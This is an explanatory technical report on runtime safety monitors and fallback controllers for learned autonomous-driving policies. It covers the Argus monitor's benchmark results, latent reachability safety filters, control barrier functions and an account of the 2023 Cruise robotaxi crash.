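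If a checker assumes that people follow traffic rules, its guarantee doesn't cover those who break them. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a language model, and guarantees no collisions only for behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and motion models. A checker that assumed pedestrians cross only at crossings would approve the path past the van until the pedestrian appeared. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) adds that human traffic rules are much harder to formalise than they seem, so most systems encode only simple ones such as driving direction and safe distance.

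How far ahead the checker must predict also matters. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that always keeps a verified emergency manoeuvre in reserve. It accepts a new path only if it can also verify an emergency manoeuvre for the next step. Otherwise it uses the one it verified before. The planner doesn't have to verify the whole trip, but each prediction must still extend to the end of the emergency manoeuvre. Braking gently for comfort takes longer, so the predicted sets grow larger and the planner rejects more paths, which can make the car more hesitant.

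### From a steering command to a path

All these checks need to know where the car is going. A planned path provides this directly. If the policy outputs only a steering command, the checker has to roll the command forward through a model of the vehicle. A common choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel:

- rate of change of *x* = *v* cos *θ*
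- rate of change of *y* = *v* sin *θ*
- rate of change of *θ* = *v* tan *δ* / *L*
- rate of change of *v* = *a*

Here *x* and *y* give the car's position, *θ* its heading, *v* its speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels, *L* the distance between the axles, and *a* the acceleration. The checker applies these equations in small time steps.

A car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and its front wheels turned by three degrees moves about two centimetres to the side in one second at 5 km/h. At 50 km/h it moves 1.8 metres, enough to leave its lane.

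Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built such a checker for a one-tenth-scale racing car. It calculates the states the car could reach over a short period if it follows the current command. If this set overlaps an obstacle, the edge of the track or the predicted position of another car, a safety controller takes over. The checker never examines the main controller, and Musau and colleagues used it with both learned and conventional controllers.

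The check becomes less informative the further ahead it extends. A policy that outputs raw controls may change its command a fraction of a second later, so the checker can only estimate the car's path two seconds ahead. The other car's movements are also uncertain. Musau and colleagues assume that it keeps its speed and direction, so their guarantee doesn't hold if it swerves.

The checker also has to finish before the next control decision. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) puts the time available at 10 to 100 milliseconds.

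### How Argus works

Waymo and NVIDIA describe checkers for their own learned drivers, but Argus, by Wang and colleagues, comes with public code and detailed results. The only information Argus takes from the policy is its output, so it works with both strict and structured policies. The version for real sensor data uses BEVFormer, a separate neural network that combines images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view scene with the position, speed, heading and size of nearby road users. If BEVFormer uses the same cameras as the policy, a common-cause failure is still possible.

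Argus predicts three seconds ahead in 60 frames. For the car, it takes the acceleration and steering angle from the policy's path and applies the bicycle model. For other vehicles, it estimates the same two values from the change between the last two scenes. It assumes that pedestrians keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, and that static objects stay where they are.

These predictions become less reliable over time, so Argus steadily enlarges the boxes that represent vehicles, to 130% of real size for the car itself and 200% for other vehicles. Pedestrians get boxes 50% larger than their real size. The enlarged boxes serve a similar purpose to reachable sets, but they are not guaranteed to contain every possible movement. For example, a pedestrian standing at the kerb has a speed of zero, so Argus predicts that she will stay there.

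Argus looks for three types of hazard:

- Collision: the car's box will overlap another box, and the predicted moment of impact is no later than it was in the previous frame. If the policy is already braking, the impact moves further into the future and Argus doesn't count a hazard.
- Stop signal: the car will pass through the area governed by a red light or stop sign without stopping. Argus represents a stop sign as a three-metre square on the road, which disappears once the car has stopped there.
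- Stalling: the car has almost come to a standstill where no signal requires it.

The last type deals with deadlock, which Guan and colleagues warn safety filters can cause. A checker that could only reject paths might leave the car stuck behind a construction site indefinitely.

Argus waits for several hazardous frames before it acts. For UniAD, Wang and colleagues chose a five-frame buffer in which at least four frames must show a collision or stop-signal hazard. Argus takes over for stalling only when every entry in a separate buffer shows a stall. After taking over, it keeps checking the policy's new paths and returns control only after 20 consecutive hazard-free frames.

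During a takeover, a component called the mitigator drives the car. It draws a smooth curve to the next navigation point and places it on a grid of one-metre cells. It marks cells as blocked if they are within half a car's length of a road boundary or static obstacle. Where the curve crosses blocked cells, a search algorithm finds a detour, penalising sharp turns and straying from the original curve.

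To set the speed, the mitigator uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that researchers developed to describe how drivers follow one another:

acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s**/*s*)²]

*s** = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*))

The car accelerates towards its desired speed *v*₀ unless the actual gap *s* is too small compared with the desired gap *s**. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance the car travels during the time gap *T*, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δ*v*. The parameters *a* and *b* are the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate.

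The formula normally considers only the vehicle in front. Argus also applies it to every road user on a predicted collision course, to static obstacles on the path and to stop signals, and uses the lowest resulting speed. In a test on ten routes with all three policies, adding these cases to the basic formula reduced collisions by 80% on average. Adding only the detours eliminated stalls.

### What Argus achieved in simulation

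Wang and colleagues tested Argus in CARLA with TCP, UniAD and VAD. They used Bench2Drive's 220 short, hazard-filled routes and 20 much longer routes from another CARLA benchmark. A route counts as a success if the car finishes it in time without a violation. The driving score, out of 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for violations. The table includes a version of Argus that gets perfect information about the scene from the simulator instead of using BEVFormer.

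| Policy | Checker | Success, Bench2Drive | Driving score, Bench2Drive | Collisions per km, Bench2Drive | Driving score, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | None | 14.6% | 39.3 | 8.2 | 0.84 |
| TCP | Argus, cameras | 32.7% | 60.2 | 4.3 | 1.56 |
| TCP | Argus, perfect information | 38.6% | 64.7 | 4.2 | 2.03 |
| UniAD | None | 14.1% | 44.6 | 10.7 | 0.50 |
| UniAD | Argus, cameras | 39.6% | 68.6 | 4.9 | 2.11 |
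| UniAD | Argus, perfect information | 52.3% | 75.9 | 3.9 | 2.27 |
| VAD | None | 17.3% | 43.3 | 10.7 | 0.37 |
| VAD | Argus, cameras | 39.1% | 67.0 | 5.2 | 1.60 |
| VAD | Argus, perfect information | 44.6% | 71.5 | 4.1 | 2.09 |

Using cameras, Argus more than doubled each policy's success rate on Bench2Drive. TCP gained almost as much as the other two, although it is a strict policy. The failure rate was still high, and even with Argus, the cars collided roughly every 200 metres on these routes.

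Wang and colleagues report that Argus improves the driving score by 150% on average, the mean of a 54% gain on Bench2Drive and a 247% gain on the long routes. Every policy scored below 1 out of 100 on the long routes without Argus. UniAD's score there rose from 0.50 to 2.11, a gain of more than 300% but only 1.6 points. No policy completed a long route successfully, with or without Argus. The 54% gain on Bench2Drive, which corresponds to 21 to 24 points, is a better summary of what the checker achieved.

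The reported 64% reduction in violations is also an average across collisions, missed stop signals and stalls on both benchmarks. On Bench2Drive, Argus with cameras reduced collisions by 51% and stalls by 75%.

The takeover decisions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.94 when scored by Wang and colleagues' three-second rule, which can misjudge successful takeovers. Precision would probably be much lower in everyday traffic, where hazards are rarer.

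The results were sensitive to some of the settings. On the ten-route test with UniAD, acting on a single hazardous frame gave a precision of 0.30 and a success rate of 30%, compared with 0.67 and 60% for the chosen settings. Without enlarged boxes, recall fell from 1.0 to 0.67. Boxes larger than the chosen ones kept recall at 1.0 but reduced the success rate to 20%, probably because the car kept responding to hazards that weren't there. These comparisons are rough, since the outcome of a single route changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

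The monitor's speed is a bigger concern for a real car. It took about 365 milliseconds per frame, nearly all of it to build the bird's-eye-view scene. With perfect information from the simulator, the same checks took under four milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because the monitor runs in parallel with the policy and UniAD itself needs about 535 milliseconds per frame. But the predictions are based on 20 frames a second, or one every 50 milliseconds, so the simulation presumably paused until both networks had finished. On the road, with the same hardware, the monitor would need about 1.5 seconds to process four hazardous frames in a row, but in the parked-van example it has roughly 0.7 seconds to raise the alarm. Argus stopped UniAD in time to avoid a pedestrian who emerged from behind a parked vehicle at night, but UniAD was travelling at only 18 km/h.

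### Cameras compared with perfect information

The version with perfect information eliminated every stop-signal violation on both benchmarks, whereas the camera version eliminated about half of them on Bench2Drive, which shows how much of the remaining danger comes from poor perception. Stop signs don't move, so a checker that knows exactly where one is can easily enforce it.

Perfect information made much less difference to collisions. It reduced them by 57% on Bench2Drive, only six percentage points more than the camera version did. Better cameras or a better BEVFormer would therefore prevent few of the remaining collisions. The likely causes are wrong predictions of how others will move, late takeovers, and situations that the mitigator can't resolve. Some collisions may have been unavoidable whatever the car did.

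The checker's effect varied with the manoeuvre. On routes that test emergency braking, UniAD's success rate rose from 20% to 65% with a camera-based checker and to 77% with a checker given perfect information. On overtaking routes, VAD's success rate stayed at 20% with the camera-based checker but rose to 44% with perfect information. Overtaking requires the checker to locate a gap in traffic some distance away, which is harder than detecting an obstacle straight ahead.

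Simulated streets are simpler than real ones, so the small improvement in collisions also doesn't mean that perception is nearly solved. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on a large collection of everyday photographs. It found only 64.3% of the people in them and gave no sign that it had missed the rest. The photographs include many small and partly hidden people who would not matter to a driver, so YOLOv8 might do better in a road test.

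Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor for the detector. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image if the two don't match. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. This is a substantial improvement, but the car then needs a second monitor to check the first, and a way to respond when an image is rejected.

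A checker can also use more varied sensors. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes one that compares camera and lidar data to find missed or imaginary objects, and uses a vision-language model to help judge the scene. Fixed rules then score each path for collisions, road boundaries, lane keeping and progress. If every path fails, the system builds alternatives from simple manoeuvres, such as braking, reversing or passing an obstacle, and scores them by the same rules. On Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations, the system improved the scores of UniAD and two newer policies, and almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals.

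These results are encouraging, but for this benchmark the developers supplemented the detector with modules they had trained to detect pedestrians and static obstacles. The detector also comes from BridgeDrive, one of the three policies tested, so the checker was less independent when checking BridgeDrive's plans. In some cases where a collision was avoided, the car ended up stopped because there was no acceptable manoeuvre.

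*DriveVer* (2026) judges paths with a learned evaluator instead of rules, and the evaluator can be attached to several end-to-end planners. In one example, it moved a path further from a bus that the original plan would have hit. A learned evaluator can also favour a better position in the lane, which a collision rule would ignore. But engineers can't verify it any more easily than the planner, so it lacks the main advantage of a simple checker.

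### The formal guarantee

Wang and colleagues also offer a formal guarantee that the car is safe whenever the mitigator is driving, and that when the policy is driving, the car is either safe or, if a takeover is necessary, will be safe in the next frame. They argue that the car starts in a safe state, that the monitor detects every hazard of the three defined types given accurate perception and dynamics, that the mitigator then keeps the car safe, and that the switch to the mitigator takes less than one frame.

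The experiments show that these conditions don't hold in practice. The gap between the two versions of Argus shows that BEVFormer's scenes are imperfect. Even with perfect scenes, the condition on dynamics would fail, because Argus would still assume that a turning car keeps turning and a walking pedestrian keeps walking. If the guarantee failed only because of perception, the version with perfect information should have prevented nearly all collisions, except those in which someone else ran into the car.

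The mitigator uses the Intelligent Driver Model, which controls the distance to something ahead. Its guarantee therefore covers rear-end collisions and stalling, but not collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from the side.

The model's parameters are also a problem. Wang and colleagues set the maximum acceleration to 11 m/s², which would take a car from standstill to 100 km/h in 2.5 seconds. They set the comfortable braking rate to 20 m/s², two and a half times the rate of the hard stop on a dry road in the earlier example. These values may suit the simulator, but ordinary tyres can't provide that much grip.

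High acceleration and braking values also make the car brake later. At 36 km/h, the desired gap to a stationary obstacle is 9.9 metres, but it would be 19.4 metres with an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a braking rate of 5 m/s². The formula increases the braking rate as the gap shrinks, with no upper limit. If Argus takes over at 36 km/h, its desired speed where the limit is 50 km/h, with a pedestrian five metres ahead, the formula gives a braking rate of about 43 m/s². A car that can brake at only 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h.

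No controller could avoid that collision by braking alone, so the guarantee depends on the takeover happening early enough. In the Simplex arrangement, the states where a takeover is still early enough form the recovery region, and the proof doesn't show that Argus always switches inside it. The switch takes only 0.003 milliseconds, but the buffer delays it until at least four frames have shown a hazard. Even in simulated time, that adds 0.15 seconds after the first hazardous frame, so the car can't always be safe in the next frame.

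A stronger guarantee would have to use the braking the car can achieve and include the delay from the buffer and the perception system. It would also need a bound on how other road users move, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or reachable-set checking. Each of these changes would make Argus intervene earlier, and probably more often when no intervention was needed.

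## Can a safety boundary be learned from sensor data?

Argus starts from a reconstructed scene, so it misses whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Another research group skips the list of objects and trains a network to judge from camera images whether the car can still avoid a failure.

### The last moment at which the car can be saved

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that an action breaking no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. In the Simplex arrangement, such a state lies outside the recovery region.

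A safety boundary depends on what the best available response could still achieve, whereas a probe of the policy's activations estimates how likely that particular policy is to fail. A bad policy heading for a wall 100 metres away will probably crash without intervention, but the fallback has plenty of time to prevent it. If someone steps out three metres ahead, even an excellent policy can't prevent a crash.

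Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for finding this boundary. It starts with a margin ℓ(*s*), which is negative if state *s* is a failure, and calculates a value *V* for each state:

*V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*. The value is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

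Four states are enough to model the parked-van example. The margin is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, or −1 after a collision. The car can either continue for one second or brake to a stop, which takes 12 metres.

| State | Margin ℓ | If the car brakes | If the car carries on | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching: 20 m away at 40 km/h | 20 | Stopped | Late | 8 |
| Late: 9 m away at 40 km/h | 9 | Collision | Collision | −1 |
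| Stopped: 8 m away | 8 | Stopped | Stopped | 8 |
| Collision | −1 | Collision | Collision | −1 |

Both actions lead from "late" to a collision, so the value there is min(9, −1) = −1, even though the margin itself is positive. The value of "approaching" is min(20, max(8, −1)) = 8. If the policy proposes to carry on from "approaching", the filter brakes instead, because the next state would have a negative value.

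If the geometry is known and there are only a few variables, a computer can calculate the safety boundary on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is infeasible for raw images, which contain thousands of them.

### Learning the boundary from images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved the calculation into a learned latent representation. Building and using their latent safety filter takes four steps:

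1. Engineers train a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a latent vector and predicts the next vector for any proposed action.
2. They train a classifier on observations labelled safe or failed. It supplies the margin ℓ for each latent vector.
3. Reinforcement learning estimates the value *V* and the safest action, using sequences that the world model predicts. The robot doesn't have to fail again during this step.
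4. In operation, the filter predicts the result of the policy's proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is too low, the filter substitutes the safest action.

Like Argus, the filter needs only the policy's proposed action, so it could in principle guard a strict end-to-end policy.

The first test used a simulated toy car that moves at a constant 1 m/s, steers left, right or straight ahead, and must avoid one fixed obstacle. The filter received an image and the car's heading. Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the true boundary for this simple case, and compared with it, the filter wrongly labelled only 0.3% of all states as safe. Its safest actions avoided a collision from 240 of 250 starting states where that was possible. A version that was given the car's exact position avoided a collision from 246.

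The other tests used robot arms. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one run, the classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, the last, when the blocks had fallen. The value had already turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. A real arm with a badly trained policy spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled a single sweet.

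Step 3 requires a change to the recursion. To make the learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor γ, slightly below 1:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ)ℓ(*s*) + γ min{ℓ(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) points out that some discounted formulas change what the boundary means. In the four-state example, γ = 0.99 gives "late" a value of 0.09 − 0.99 = −0.9, which is still negative. But γ = 0.8 gives it a value of 1.8 − 0.8 = +1, so the filter would treat a hopeless state as safe. Setting the threshold above zero gives some protection. Nakamura and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3 on the real arm and 0.4 in the block task to allow for numerical errors and delays.

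Their filter also has to learn a new value function whenever engineers add a type of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter for many possible failures, and a user specifies what to avoid by supplying an image of it.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely would be unpleasant in a car. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. A barrier function *h* is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the filter permits an action only if

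*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) *h*(current state)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the car's safety margin may shrink. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

The spare distance *h* is the gap to the pedestrian minus the stopping distance. At 20 metres and 40 km/h, the car has about 7.8 metres to spare. If α is 0.1 and the filter acts every tenth of a second, at least 7.1 metres must remain after the next step. Continuing at the same speed would leave only 6.7 metres, so the filter brakes gently, at about 1.7 m/s². The switching filter would brake only when almost no spare distance remained, and then at the full 7 m/s².

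*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) is an early application to camera images. It adds to a driving network a layer called BarrierNet, which solves this kind of optimisation for each command. Because the layer is differentiable, engineers can calculate how a small change in the earlier layers would alter the final command, and so can train the network and its barrier together. But the constraint is a formula about the system's state, so it protects the real car only if the network infers that state correctly from the images.

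*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value from a latent safety filter as *h* instead of a hand-written formula. This makes corrections smoother, but any errors in the value carry over to the barrier.

### Tests on vehicles

Latent safety filters have mostly been tested on robot arms. Chen, Francis and colleagues ran the closest driving experiment in an older paper, *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021). They trained a network to estimate the safety value from a racing car's camera view and speed, then tested it in a racing simulator, where the main difficulty is handling a car at its physical limits rather than predicting what pedestrians will do.

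Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding test on a real vehicle in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. They learned a value function for a vehicle model with eight variables, using the shape of the nearby boundaries and the road's friction as inputs rather than a camera-based latent representation. Used as a barrier function on a full-scale car, it kept the car within its lateral limits in every session, including autonomous racing and driving that deliberately challenged the filter, with accelerations close to 1 *g*. This is good evidence that a learned boundary can work near the limits of tyre grip, but the test did not examine whether a network can find that boundary in an image.

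*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) lies between the two. Its filter reads an image, but the image is an overhead map that already marks occupied areas. Training used 20 simulated tracks, and the tests included three new ones and a small remote-controlled car on a real track. On a public road, a perception system would first have to produce that map, which reintroduces the problem that latent filters were meant to avoid.

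Another option is to keep the objects in the world model. *SafeDrive* (2026) represents important road users and parts of the road individually, predicts their future states and uses these predictions to assess each candidate path. It is easier to notice that a pedestrian is missing from such a model than from an undivided latent vector.

### When the world model is wrong

Reachability analysis gives a firm guarantee when the state and its dynamics are known, but a latent safety filter learns both from data. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly solved value function would offer assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each contain errors. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds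 that learning a good value function takes many samples, and that a network can lose what it learned earlier as training continues.

Changes in appearance caused less trouble than changes in physics. The filter trained on a red bag of sweets also prevented spills from green and purple bags of the same brand, and on a table with a black cloth. It failed with two stiffer kinds of bag from another brand. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move. A safety filter for a car would have the same problem on a wet road that looks almost dry.

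The training data also need to include failures, or the world model may make absurd predictions about them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained for a toy car without examples of the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the predicted path entered that area, the model's next image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the area is harmless.

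Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent vector and treats strong disagreement among them as a second kind of failure. The filter therefore avoids both known dangers and states where the prediction is unreliable. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a value that similar new examples will rarely exceed.

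In a toy-car test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%. In 1,000 simulated runs of a block-pulling task, the robot arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode about 38% of the actions and left 8% of the runs unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the original filter.

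The conformal threshold limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree whenever they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a toy car entered a slippery patch and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks agreed on a wrong prediction, so UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low until the collision. Copies of a driving policy trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction in the same way.

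Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent vector that the world model predicted with the one the encoder produces from the next observation. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of states the filter checks around the next prediction. The filter then acts on the lowest value in that range. In the slippery patch, this made the filter intervene early enough to avoid the obstacle.

They also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that handled a tomato in a dustpan. When the filter received outdated camera images, their method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier method. It took about 40 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, roughly twice as long as the others. In simulation, it also left more tasks unfinished when the world model was badly wrong.

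Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the range that the filter accounts for, but the bound is loose. With the settings for their simulated arm and a run of 100 steps, it allows errors outside the range in up to 47% of steps. The proof also doesn't show that the resulting actions are safe, and Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and offers no formal safety guarantee. On the road, the filter may not detect ice until the car is already braking on it. From 50 km/h, braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres. Half the grip doubles that to about 28 metres, so a car that started braking 14 metres from an obstacle would hit it.

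*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) builds a margin for error into the planning itself. It uses conformal prediction to bound the world model's errors and keeps the planner within the part of the latent space that the calibration data cover. Its guarantee assumes that errors in operation resemble those in calibration, which may fail when conditions change, such as when roads first ice over in winter.

### When the image does not show the danger

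A world model can predict images accurately and still miss a danger that the images don't reveal. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied two versions of this problem with a real robot arm. In the first, the camera can't show whether the situation is already unsafe. In the second, the camera can show the failure once it happens, but not that it is coming.

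In the first version, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter with only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it in all 20. Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model that received ordinary images but had to reproduce the infrared ones as well. Its filter also succeeded in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures. The model had learned from the extra training that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't determine the wax's temperature.

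The second version is more like the case of the pedestrian behind the van. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. With an ordinary camera, the world model put the chance of a spill below 20% in more than half of the cases where rice then spilled. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose a stricter threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. The arm spilled rice in 14% of 50 new trials with a full bottle. But with this threshold, the filter also blocked most harmless movements. It let the arm tilt an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for a filter that also had a touch sensor.

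In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain why a filter that catches every unsafe situation cannot avoid rejecting some safe ones. If an encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent vector, the filter has to treat them alike. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent vectors and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe example must refuse at least that share of the safe ones. Suppose 1,000 safe moments from a car's recordings include 90 beside parked vans, and these share a cell with ten moments when a pedestrian was about to step out. The overlap is then at least 9%, and such a filter has to brake in the 90 safe moments to catch all ten unsafe ones.

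Calibration can still limit how many dangerous actions the filter accepts with any encoder. If the limit is 5%, the filter will accept at most five in 100 dangerous actions on average, if they resemble the calibration examples. With a poor encoder, the filter meets the same limit by refusing more safe actions. In a simulated task in which a ball had to pass obstacles, the best of three designs left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. That design had the lowest overlap and refused the fewest safe actions.

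A separate encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, but it cannot add anything that the sensors did not record. If the van hides the pedestrian completely, the image is the same whether or not she is there. The filter must either slow the car beside every such van or sometimes brake too late.

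## What should the car do once the alarm sounds?

Most of the systems described so far brake when an alarm sounds. Braking is right when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, but it can be dangerous on a railway crossing or with a lorry close behind. The alternatives need more time, better information or more working equipment, and the fault that set off the alarm may have removed some of these.

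### What each response needs

The table compares six responses for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The stopping times assume braking at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay for an emergency stop, and at a gentle 2 m/s² for a stop at the roadside.

| Response | Time | Sensing | Working hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2 seconds | On a straight road, only the car's own speed and heading | Brakes and their controller |
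| Steer to a safe stop | At least 7 seconds | Lanes, kerb, free space and nearby traffic | Steering, brakes, outward sensors and a computer |
| Switch to a simpler planner | A fraction of a second to switch | A full picture of the road and its users | The same, with the planner unaffected by the policy's fault |
| Adapt the policy and replan | Roughly 0.05 to 0.1 seconds more per plan | The policy's usual sensors | Everything the policy uses, plus spare computing power |
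| Ask a remote operator | Seconds to minutes | Cameras that show a person what is happening | A radio link, available staff and a car that can wait safely |
| Alert the driver | Several seconds | Whatever the car needs to keep driving meanwhile | A complete driving system until the driver takes over |

A simpler planner, such as Argus's mitigator, is the most capable automatic fallback because it can keep the car moving. But if it relies on the same cameras as the driving policy, mud on the lenses disables both, though the car could still brake in its lane.

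Human help is too slow for sudden hazards, but it can be useful when the car has time to wait, for example at a blocked road. If the car alerts its driver, something still has to drive until the driver takes over. If that is the policy, the car depends on a system that the monitor has just flagged because it may be unreliable.

A car can also combine responses by stopping at once and then asking a remote operator before it moves again. A 2023 crash in San Francisco showed why asking the operator can matter.

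### A safe stop that was not safe

An automated fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition, and engineers call the driving that gets the car there a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, J3016 requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk, so a car stopped in a traffic lane could qualify, as could one parked at the kerb.

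On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman uses investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid her |
| −0.41 s | The robotaxi's collision checker predicts a crash |
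| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and it slows down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about six metres |

The checker predicted the crash 0.37 seconds after the pedestrian entered the lane. The first response came too late, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her.

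The second response made things worse because the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. The car's body had largely hidden the pedestrian from the lidar. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not recognise what they were. A map error contributed to the decision to move, but the engineering investigation found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have found nothing wrong.

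The car could have kept dragging the pedestrian for up to 30 metres. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's body, and a simple check on the car's own motion detected that it wasn't moving as it should. The check didn't require any understanding of the scene.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected when the car was already pulling over, and the video they received showed the pedestrian on the bonnet. Waiting a few seconds would have given them a chance to intervene, and it would have had little downside because the car had already stopped.

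California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, according to the investigation report the company filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The department said the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise had failed to disclose it.

Cruise's software tracked and classified individual road users and used a separate learned component to predict their movements, so the crash is not an example of a strict end-to-end policy failing. But any driving system can make the same mistake if its fallback starts a manoeuvre based on a wrong diagnosis.

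### Keeping a way out open

A fallback is more dependable if the car has planned it before the alarm sounds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a method that plans the fallback during normal driving. It extends model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

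Engineers begin by defining a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without its perception system. For a delivery drone, this could be all the states in which it has landed in a field. The controller then repeats three steps:

1. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan uses only sensors that should survive a perception failure, such as those for speed and orientation.
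2. It checks that the fallback plan reaches the recovery set despite any disturbance or perception error within set limits.
3. It carries out the shared first action. If there is no alarm, it plans again. If there is one, it follows the rest of the last fallback plan.

The check in the second step requires that

*R*(*k*) ⊆ *S* for *k* = 0, 1, …, *T*, and *R*(*T* + 1) ⊆ *S*ᵣ

where *R*(*k*) contains every state the machine could be in after *k* steps of the fallback plan, *S* contains the allowed states and *S*ᵣ is the recovery set. Because both plans begin with the same action, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid one step later.

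Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine stays within its limits if the alarm sounds no later than the first moment the perception error exceeds its bound. A safe fallback is then still available when the alarm sounds. If the monitor misses that moment, the proof no longer applies.

One method uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from runs in which perception failed. The chance of missing a failure is at most δ + 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of recorded failures and δ is a limit that the engineers choose. Keeping the total below 5% takes at least 20 recorded failures. The bound weakens when conditions differ from those in the recorded runs.

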